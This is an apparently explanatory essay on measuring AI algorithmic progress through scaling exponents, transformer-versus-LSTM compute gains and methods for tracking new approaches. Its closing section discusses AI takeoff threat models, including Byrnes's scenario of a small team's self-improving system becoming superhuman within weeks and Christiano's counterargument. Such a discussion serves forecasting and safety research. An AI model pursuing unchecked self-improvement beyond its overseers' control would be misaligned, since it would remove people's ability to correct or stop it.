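A transformer keeps the numbers for every earlier token instead of compressing them into one memory. At each position it computes a *query*, which represents what to look for, and compares it with a *key* at every earlier position. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the information stored at those positions. In "The keys that the man left on the kitchen table were", a transformer predicting "were" can give a large weight directly to "keys". An LSTM has to keep the fact that the subject is plural in its memory through the eight words in between.

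During training the whole text is already known, so a transformer can process all positions at once, which suits graphics chips. An LSTM must finish each token before it starts the next. However, the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 128 tokens requires 8,256 comparisons, counting each token's comparison with itself, and a text of 1,024 tokens requires 524,800.

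In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers that had the same number of parameters (the numbers a network learns) and were trained on 1,024-token stretches of web text. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. An average over all positions would have understated the transformer's advantage on those later tokens.

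### From scaling exponents to a compute-equivalent gain

The loss of a language model is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5%, and a loss of 4.4 to 1.2%. Some loss would remain even in a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Subtracting this irreducible part leaves the *reducible loss*, which falls as a power of training compute:

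reducible loss = A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, α is the scaling exponent, and A sets the height of the curve. The curve is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic axes. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 11% if α is 0.05 and by 21% if α is 0.10.

The *compute-equivalent gain*, G, is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new one needs only C/G to reach the same loss:

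A_old · C^(−α_old) = A_new · (C/G)^(−α_new)

Solving for G gives

G = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and G is constant. A new method that saves half the compute in a small test would then save half in the largest training run too. If the new method has the larger exponent, G grows as C^(1 − α_old/α_new), as long as both lines stay straight.

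### Measuring the two slopes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured these slopes directly. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web pages, using roughly 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the adjustments a network makes during training) at each of eleven sizes and fitted a trend to the best rates. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the lowest loss at each amount of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ operations, and fitted a line to the results.

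| Design | Scaling exponent α | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer, close to the 2017 original | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | 86.2 |

At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's gain increased because going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes an LSTM about 98 times as much compute and a transformer about 27 times as much. The scaling exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gain grows as the LSTM's compute to the power of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by 1.9.

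Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 77 at the amount of compute in use when the transformer appeared in 2017. These figures changed somewhat between versions of the study, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes about 6, 28 and 91.

The next table shows the two fitted lines over a wider range. Its gains are slightly lower than the published ones because the published exponents are rounded.

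| LSTM compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.3 | 10¹³ | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest LSTM in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The LSTM line reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at nearly 10¹⁸ operations, so even the 29-fold gain seems to include a short extrapolation.

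### Improvements with a fixed gain

Most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved a modest share of compute. They swapped individual parts of a small transformer for older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, the simple formula a network applies between its layers, and 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding each token's position in the text. It needed 1.87 times as much when the numbers inside the network were rescaled after each layer instead of before it. Different learning rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

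These gains did not multiply. The older transformer in the experiment lacked four such changes, and multiplying their separate estimates predicted a 3.55-fold gain for the modern one, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. They also found that the papers introducing an innovation usually reported larger gains than later tests found. An estimate of progress that multiplies published gains will therefore be too high.

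They treat these improvements as having a fixed gain because the two transformers have nearly the same slope, as did transformers trained with two different optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters). But if the difference between the two transformers' slopes, 0.089 and 0.093, is real, the modern transformer's advantage over the older one would double after seven tenfold increases in compute.

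These four changes took the field several years and made the transformer only 1.33 times as efficient to train as its 2017 form. This is a problem for the idea of judging a challenger against its own earlier versions, because an analyst who tracked that number would have seen a slowly improving technology. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM came from its steeper slope, which it had from the start, and the advantage grew as developers spent more on compute.

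### 63% a year or nothing

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical series of models to show how much the choice of reference matters. Each model is a modern transformer with a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense transformer uses all its parameters. The design stays the same throughout the series, but training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, as it has for leading models.

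The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year (k = 0.49) when measured against LSTMs, which would be a fiftyfold increase in eight years. It does not grow relative to dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. The formula for G gives a similar result for the LSTM comparison. The gain rises by about 50% a year if the LSTM's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or by about 75% if the transformer's compute grows at that rate.

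Both rates describe the same models correctly. The 63% means that an LSTM of equal quality takes more computing power relative to a transformer every year, which matters to someone deciding whether to replace LSTMs. This rate would drop to zero at once if computing budgets stopped growing. The 0% means that researchers have found nothing new since the series began.

Forethought disputes the 0% figure, citing two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts rises with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. If either is right, the series would show some growth against dense transformers too. The argument would still hold, because that growth would come from compute and would disappear against a mixture-of-experts reference.

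An improvement rate for an AI method is therefore incomplete unless it is stated with the reference method and the amount of compute, and most published rates are not. The best-known rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

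Their main statistical model lets efficiency improve with time but gives all designs the same exponents. It gives the transformer a fixed proportional advantage, a 4.6% lower reducible loss, which is equivalent to a gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). They also tried models whose exponents change over time and found the change negligible. But research progress and compute grew together in their data, a weakness that Chan and colleagues describe, so a gain that grew because budgets grew could look like a steady flow of inventions.

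Ho and colleagues warned that extrapolating their trend ignores how an innovation's value depends on scale, and that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer in small models. They also quoted a much larger estimate of the transformer's gain, 61-fold, which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured on English-to-French translation. The two estimates compare the transformer with different older models, on different tasks and with different amounts of compute, so a gain that depends on scale could explain part of the gap between 7-fold and 61-fold.

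The measured progress depends partly on growing compute. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 21,400-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, at the compute typical of each year. According to Forethought, the gain is only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations throughout. By that estimate, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the improvement comes from the switch from LSTM to transformer.

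The growth rate used also affects estimates of returns to research effort. A doubling every 13 months is a growth rate of 0.64 a year, and using 0.64 instead of 1.1 lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.3 to 0.75. The new figure is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but it is below 1 rather than above it.

### When small tests mislead

Hestness, Narang and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, improved at almost exactly the same rate when given more training data. They inferred that researchers could search for better designs on small datasets, because the design that did best there should keep the same relative advantage on large ones.

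That inference fails if the slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a superior method may look only modestly better, or even worse, at small scale. If extended to less compute, their lines for the LSTM and the transformer would cross at about 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would perform better below that. The exact crossing point is unreliable because it is at a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute used to fit the lines.

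*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared the two designs in speech recognition, training both on 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries recorded in people's homes. Each network had to predict the next few moments of sound. The LSTM did better among the smaller models, but the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167. Halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times for the transformer. Neural translation likewise did worse than the established phrase-based method in small tests but had the steeper slope.

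Even when the better method is ahead in a small test, its lead can be too small to trust. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. At the LSTM's slope, achieving the same improvement by adding compute would take about eight times as much. The transformer's advantage at a reducible loss of 3.4 was a factor of 7.9, so one bad setting could have hidden it or doubled it on a logarithmic scale.

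Such mistakes matter less at larger scales. Forethought argues that even an awful implementation of the transformer would now easily beat an LSTM, because it might still be a hundred times more efficient, rather than a thousand. A method with a steeper slope therefore becomes harder to overlook as computing budgets grow. By then, however, comparing current levels also reveals the advantage, so the slope is most useful at smaller scales, where it is hardest to measure.

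The gain can also fall before it rises. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models rather than more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. It gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, practically none at 10¹⁹, and about 9 at 2 × 10²³. Someone who measured the gain only at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ would have concluded that it was vanishing.

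Other methods work better in small tests than at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out low-quality training text helped when compute was scarce but helped less as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best.

### How firm the slopes are

The transformer's measured slope is fairly certain. An independent study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, which used the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM's slope is less certain because hardly anyone has studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their settings from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs and confirmed that two-layer networks did worse than one-layer networks. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find an LSTM that scales better; finding good settings for large transformers took the field years.

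The training set-up could bias the comparison either way. Training traced each of the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which may have kept the LSTM from learning to use its memory over longer distances. But both designs processed stretches of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage lies in later tokens, so longer stretches might have widened the gap.

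The largest uncertainty comes from extrapolating from the experiments to the much larger models that matter. The biggest transformer in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2 × 10²³, a million times more. Their statistical margins on the exponents are at most 0.001, but these cover only uncertainty in fitting the lines, not in how the models were tuned.

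To test how much the slopes matter, the researchers raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The revised study's estimate of total efficiency gains by 2023, 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In every case, the LSTM-to-transformer switch and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with compute in these experiments, but not to estimate how much it grew in the largest models.

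Two earlier studies found little or no difference in slope between designs, but they measured improvement with more data, not more compute. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent networks, so their result is not evidence about transformers. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared a transformer with a hybrid for English-to-German translation, using up to 512 million sentence pairs, and found that one exponent fitted both. The hybrid could match the transformer by training on a constant multiple of the data. But it used an LSTM only to write the translation, and a transformer still read the source sentence.

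*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) presents a more direct challenge by comparing transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. The scaling exponents are 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM at 22 tokens per parameter, and 0.048 and 0.047 at 220. At the 22-token ratio, the transformer's efficiency relative to the xLSTM would rise by only about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 90% relative to the older LSTM in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

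The two results are compatible if the redesign corrected what limited the LSTM. In that case, the shallow slope was specific to the 2010s LSTM and did not apply to every network with a running memory, just as the slow improvement of lead-acid batteries did not apply to all batteries. An investor who dismissed the whole family because of the old slope would have missed the newer design. Alternatively, Gundlach and colleagues may have tuned their LSTMs poorly, which made the original slope look shallower than it was.

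Researchers disagree about whether a new design can change the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that some designs do, while Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that, for current language models, design changes only the coefficient A.

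## How to track the improvement rate of a young AI approach

Whether a new design seems to change a scaling exponent depends partly on how carefully researchers train it. Chen and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such designs because they did not tune each one separately. When they trained one of their own modified transformers with the standard transformer's settings, its steeper slope disappeared. A procedure for tracking a young approach therefore has to cover training as well as measurement:

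1. Choose a task and several sub-tasks, and keep them the same from year to year.
2. Choose a reference method and freeze one version of it.
3. Train the challenger and the reference at several scales, on the same data and with equal tuning.
4. Fit a slope to each, with an interval.
5. Use the fitted lines to predict the result of a larger run, then do the run.
6. Repeat every year.
7. Divide the gain by the research effort behind it.

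An analyst who measures an approach's performance at several levels of compute can estimate how fast it improves with compute, years before there is enough data to estimate how fast it improves over time. Patent rankings may suggest which approaches to test, but they are too noisy to replace these measurements.

### The task and the reference

Loss is a good main score for language models because it changes even in tiny models, where most benchmark scores don't. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, trained models of six sizes and found that those below about 300 million parameters scored close to chance on most tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text, they scored about 27%, and guessing gives 25%. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. If the reference already scores 95%, a challenger can beat it by at most five percentage points,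 so even a very good challenger will seem to stop improving.

Sub-tasks can reveal differences that don't show up in the loss. Siems and colleagues modified Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a recent design that, like the LSTM, compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size. Their version, Complex KDA, lets the memory rotate as well as fade from one token to the next. In the largest models of their scaling experiment, the two versions had losses of 2.105 and 2.106, a smaller gap than the 0.002 that can separate two identical training runs. But when small one-layer models had to track hidden objects that kept changing places, as in a shell game, only Complex KDA still worked on sequences much longer than those in training.

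Other sub-task scores are less trustworthy. When asked to find a hidden item in a text, KDA succeeded 32% of the time with 1,000 tokens but 94% of the time with 4,000, even though a memory that fades should do worse on the longer text. Siems and colleagues found that tiny changes to the prompt, such as an added colon, changed the results a lot, and that models often failed because they repeated the question instead of answering it. Anyone tracking improvement should keep both the content and the exact wording of each test the same.

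The choice of reference model can matter as much as the choice of task. At 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, KDA's loss was 0.058 lower than an ordinary transformer's. Siems and colleagues also trained a transformer with a well-known fix that rescales the queries and keys before comparing them. KDA's loss was only 0.033 lower than that model's, so borrowing one component removed 44% of KDA's lead. If the reference model can easily adopt part of a new approach, it should include that part.

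A young approach is worth comparing with two references. A fixed reference shows how much the approach has improved, and the best current version of the incumbent shows whether the approach is catching up. Anyone who publishes a gain should state which reference and how much compute they used.

### Equal tuning

Equal tuning should mean an equally thorough search for good settings for each design. Using identical settings favours the design they were chosen for, usually the incumbent. Siems and colleagues took their batch sizes and learning rates from a study of transformers, so KDA may perform better than their results suggest.

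Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, searching for its best basic settings, its best ratio of data to model size, and a rule for lowering the learning rate in larger models. Their main idea is *model growth*, which starts with a shallow network and adds layers partway through training by copying the trained middle layers. Early training then takes less compute, and the network gains the extra depth when it can use it. They also tested a *boundary operator*, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group.

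| Change to the standard transformer | Gain at 10¹⁸ operations | Gain at 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers alone saves the same share of compute at both scales. The boundary operator and growth save a larger share as compute increases, as a larger exponent would produce. The effect is modest, though, because the full design's gain rises by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled.

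Tuning usually takes more compute than any other part of such a study. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared several optimizers on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Training one series of eight models with AdamW, the usual optimizer, took about 880 GPU-hours, 71% of it for the largest model. The whole project took about 22 GPU-years, roughly 220 times as much. To save compute, they searched for learning rates on the smaller models and extrapolated the best ones to the largest.

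### Fitting the slopes

Suppose an analyst trains a challenger and a reference transformer at five scales and knows the irreducible loss. All the numbers in this example, including that loss, are invented. A compute-equivalent gain below 1 means the challenger needs more compute than the reference to reach the same loss.

| Training compute (operations) | Reference, reducible loss | Challenger, reducible loss | Challenger's gain |
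|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.46 | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.21 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.77 |

The challenger is worse at every scale, but its scaling exponent is 0.095 and the reference's is 0.080. The standard error of each exponent is

s ÷ √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm of compute, x̄ is its average and s is the typical scatter of the log losses around the line. For these five scales the sum is 13.3. If s is 0.005, or half a percent of the reducible loss, each exponent has a standard error of 0.0014. The difference between the exponents is then 0.015, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.020, so the challenger is catching up. The lines cross at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, but anything from 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ would fit the data.

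If the same two lines instead have a scatter of 2%, perhaps because some runs had poor settings, the intervals for the exponents overlap: 0.067 to 0.093 for the reference and 0.082 to 0.108 for the challenger. The interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.034. The challenger may overtake soon or never, and the analyst can't tell which, so reporting that the two designs scale equally well would be a mistake.

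With a scatter of 1.2%, the two intervals would still overlap slightly, even though the difference would be clearly above zero. An analyst should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself rather than rely on whether the two intervals overlap.

Repeating all ten runs would double the compute and narrow the uncertain interval to between 0.003 and 0.027. Adding two smaller scales, 10¹⁷ and 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, would narrow it slightly more, to between 0.005 and 0.025, with only 0.3% more compute. But this works only if the smaller models lie on the same straight line as the larger ones, and very small models often don't.

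Another problem in real studies is that nobody knows the irreducible loss. Ferbach and colleagues fitted the same AdamW results with different limits on that loss. The exponent was 0.048 when the irreducible loss was close to zero and 0.074 when it was about 1.05. Two studies can therefore report very different exponents for identical data if they limit the irreducible loss differently.

Siems and colleagues' results show how much this can affect a comparison. They trained each design at 30 combinations of size and data and fitted

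loss = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^c

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α, β and c are constants. They estimated intervals by refitting the formula to random resamples of the results. The table compares KDA with the better of the two transformers.

| | Transformer | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| α, for model size | 0.429 (0.385 to 0.461) | 0.528 (0.515 to 0.545) |
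| β, for data | 0.391 (0.297 to 0.486) | 0.425 (0.380 to 0.465) |
| c | 0.450 (0.362 to 0.524) | 0.436 (0.395 to 0.461) |
| E, irreducible loss | 1.09 (0.70 to 1.27) | 1.21 (1.05 to 1.30) |

KDA appears clearly better on model size, where the intervals don't overlap, but the intervals for data overlap almost completely. How loss falls with compute depends on both exponents. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is cαβ/(α + β), which is 0.103 for KDA and 0.092 for the transformer.

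The difference comes from the irreducible loss. Siems and colleagues also fitted every design with the same value, 0.964, taken from a larger study. The compute exponent is then 0.084 for both KDA and the transformer, and between 0.084 and 0.085 for all six designs tested. In these fits, KDA's advantage looks constant, equivalent to roughly 1.4 times as much compute in the largest models. This agrees with Liu and Gore's view that design changes only the height of the curve. Chen and colleagues still found different exponents when they used one irreducible loss for all their designs, so their result doesn't come from fitting a different irreducible loss to each design.

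Ferbach and colleagues added a second power of compute to the formula, so that one term describes the steep early improvement and the other the slower improvement at large scale. Across five optimizers, the exponent of the early term ranged from 0.211 to 0.218 and that of the later term from 0.029 to 0.030. The optimizers therefore improve with compute at almost the same rate, both early on and at large scale, but AdamW would need up to 40% more compute to match ADANA, the best of the five.

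Small differences in these savings still mattered over the range Ferbach and colleagues tested. ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with scale, while two other optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, did well in small models but lost part of their advantage in larger ones. The researchers say it will take more experiments to establish whether the gap between optimizers really changes with scale.

### Predicting a larger run

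A line that fits five points may not predict the sixth, so the analyst in the invented example could write down predictions for 10²¹ operations before training at that scale. With a scatter of half a percent, the lines predict a reducible loss of 0.92 for the reference (interval 0.90 to 0.94) and 0.91 for the challenger (0.89 to 0.93). If the results are 0.925 and 0.905, both are within their intervals and the challenger has overtaken the reference. If the challenger's loss is 0.95 instead, it no longer follows its line, and the analyst should withdraw the forecast.

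Predicting a run left out of the fit is a more convincing test the further that run lies beyond the fitted data. Siems and colleagues left out their largest run for each design, and their formulas predicted its loss to within about 0.003. But that run used only 1.7 times as much compute as the next largest, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a wrong exponent. Two fits with different irreducible losses, which imply different slopes, both passed it.

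Chen and colleagues went further, training a growing model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run. Its loss was 0.03 lower than they predicted. This result favors model growth, but the prediction error is large relative to the expected gain. They estimate a 1.8-fold saving at this scale, which would lower the loss by only about 0.05 at the slopes in Siems and colleagues' data.

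They also trained only the growing model at that scale. The 1.8-fold figure compares fitted lines, and nobody has checked whether the standard transformer's line holds there. They project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the budget of a modern training run and 8,000 times the compute of their largest experiment. Training both designs at the larger scale would have doubled the compute needed for the test but measured the gain directly.

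Larger runs also protect against luck, because a design that did well by chance is unlikely to meet its prediction again at ten times the scale. Suppose an analyst tracks twenty new designs, none of which really scales better than the reference. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significantly steeper slope. Chen and colleagues note that researchers proposed hundreds of alternatives to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, but none was widely adopted for almost a decade.

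### Better data counted as better design

The growing model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a suite of benchmarks called CORE, scoring 0.3865 to GPT-3's 0.3852 with about a nineteenth of the compute. Most of that reduction must come from better training text and other changes since 2020. Chen and colleagues' fitted curves show that, on the same benchmarks, growth reduces compute by a factor of only 2.5 to 3.5 relative to their own standard transformer, which leaves a factor of five to eight for the other changes. They call the comparison with GPT-3 indicative, because the two models learned from different data and GPT-3's score is another researcher's estimate.

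Better data may explain much of the progress that people attribute to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports much slower improvement when data and model size stay fixed, about 1.6-fold a year, which means halving about every 18 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the gain may come from data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

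In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tested how much of the progress came from better data and how much from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They attribute most of the progress to data. The experiment covers only the first stage of training and fairly small models, so it could miss design improvements that help more at larger scale, as the switch from LSTM to transformer did.

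A tracker can use the same method with just four models. In an invented example, a challenger's new recipe gives a 1.5-fold gain on last year's text, last year's recipe gives a fourfold gain on this year's text, and changing both gives a sixfold gain. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the sixfold gain comes from the newer text, which the incumbent can also use. Comparing only the first model with the last would wrongly credit all of it to the challenger.

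Comparisons between models trained on different text can't rely on loss alone. A model trained on news will predict news well, so the choice of test text can favour one training set over another. Benchmarks avoid some of that bias, but small models can score no better than chance on them. An analyst interested only in model design can avoid the difficulty by training every model on the same text.

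### Repeating the test and dividing by effort

Repeating the test each year shows how the challenger's results change over time as well as with compute. In the next table, which is also invented, an analyst tests a new version of the challenger each year at 10²⁰ operations and compares it with the frozen reference.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's gain | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
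| Human research so far (researcher-years) | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| AI research so far (equivalent researcher-years) | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Total effort | 20 | 50 | 160 |

The improvement rate is ln(1.50 ÷ 0.77) ÷ 2, or 0.33 a year. If the best current version of the incumbent improves at 0.14 a year against the same reference, the challenger's rate is 0.19 a year higher. Two yearly changes are too few to trust either figure, because the short-series formula gives a standard error of about 0.19 for a technology improving at this rate with typical noise.

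Performance has risen by 0.96 doublings. Human research doubled twice over the same period, which gives returns of 0.48 performance doublings per doubling of research. Total effort, which includes the work of AI systems, doubled three times, which gives returns of 0.32. An analyst who ignored the AI systems' work would overestimate the returns by half and might expect too much from hiring more people.

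AI systems already contribute to this kind of research. Siems and colleagues say the central idea of Complex KDA was their own, but they developed one of its main hypotheses with help from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Claude also proposed a mathematical change of variables that let them run the new design on existing software. A count of the paper's human researchers would leave out that work. There is no agreed way to convert AI work into researcher-years, so it is safer to record spending on AI agents separately and calculate returns with and without that spending.

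Even for human work, the returns depend on how researchers measure effort. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts people employed in occupations relevant to AI research and treats computers as capital those people use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, measures effort by research spending and starts from $5 billion a year for software.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that a wrong measure of effort undermines everything calculated from it. They first ask whether the measure has a detectable effect on progress. They find remarkably weak evidence of one for economy-wide productivity, so estimates of returns there have little support. They then estimate returns in five areas of software.

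| Area | Returns to effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Three of the four include 1, so the data can't show whether doubling effort yields more or less than double the performance in those areas. Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is below 1. *GATE* nevertheless takes a single value for software from the same research, 1.25, which is 50% higher than the chess estimate.

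Erdil and colleagues also found that dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort probably overestimates the returns in chess substantially. The standard model of research explains how that can happen. If g is the growth rate of performance, the model implies

yearly change in ln g = λ × growth rate of effort − β × g

When progress is slowing, the left side is negative, so g divided by the growth rate of effort is larger than the true returns, λ/β. Suppose performance grows at 0.8 a year and effort at 0.4, while g falls by 10% a year. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives returns of 2.0, but if λ is 0.5, the true returns are only 1.33.

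This error is especially likely with young approaches because their first gains are often the easiest. A new design may lack standard components that researchers can copy from the incumbent in a few weeks. Early neural translation, for example, lacked a way to learn from ordinary German text. An analyst should list such one-off improvements, calculate the rate without them, and check whether g is falling before dividing it by another number.

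### An approach that leaves no trend

Yearly tests are useless if a new approach becomes dominant between two of them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, says he thinks something much like a scenario people commonly discussed a decade or two ago could still happen. In that scenario, a small team builds a system that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

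In an interview with Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes argues that language models will plateau before they become truly dangerous, and that the real threat is a future kind of AI that learns the way brains do. He believes the brain's learning method has a fairly simple core. Once researchers have all of it working, he expects that getting from the first impressive results to superhuman ability will take little further work, which he guesses at 30 person-years or less.

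A team of thirty could do those 30 person-years of work in one year, and yearly tests would then record at most one change. Testing after every five person-years would give about six measurements, but only if the team let outsiders test its unfinished systems. Earlier test results might not help either. If the method works only when all its parts are in place, overall performance would stay flat while researchers built them, and an outsider might not know which sub-tasks to score.

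AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument against sudden jumps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of a system is usually easier to build. So before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will probably have built one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

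Human evolution is an obvious counterexample. Humans are vastly better at technology than chimpanzees, although the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, so a small change could produce a large gain. AI developers, by contrast, try directly to improve useful abilities. That reply is weaker for an approach that almost nobody works on, because such an approach could also have large gains that nobody has pursued.

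Christiano's argument is mainly about what the best available AI can do, while Byrnes's is about one new approach. Neural translation went from last place to first on Edinburgh's test within a year, with almost no warning for anyone tracking neural systems. But the best score on that test rose by only 2.7 points. There were weaker versions of neural translation, as Christiano would expect, including neural components inside the older systems.

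Christiano's view would gain support if weak versions of a new approach found paying users, its loss fell smoothly with compute, predictions of larger runs kept succeeding, and each doubling of performance took substantial research. Past cases could also support it if someone counted the researcher-years between a technology's first working version and its overtaking its rivals, and found that the number was usually in the thousands.

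Byrnes's view would gain support if a small team matched a much larger field after a few dozen researcher-years, especially with little compute. It would also gain support if a young approach showed no improvement on any sub-task until researchers added one missing part and all of them improved at once, or if a young approach repeatedly beat the predictions for larger runs by wide margins. Language models have kept improving since he wrote, which counts against an early plateau but is weak evidence of how a different approach would develop.
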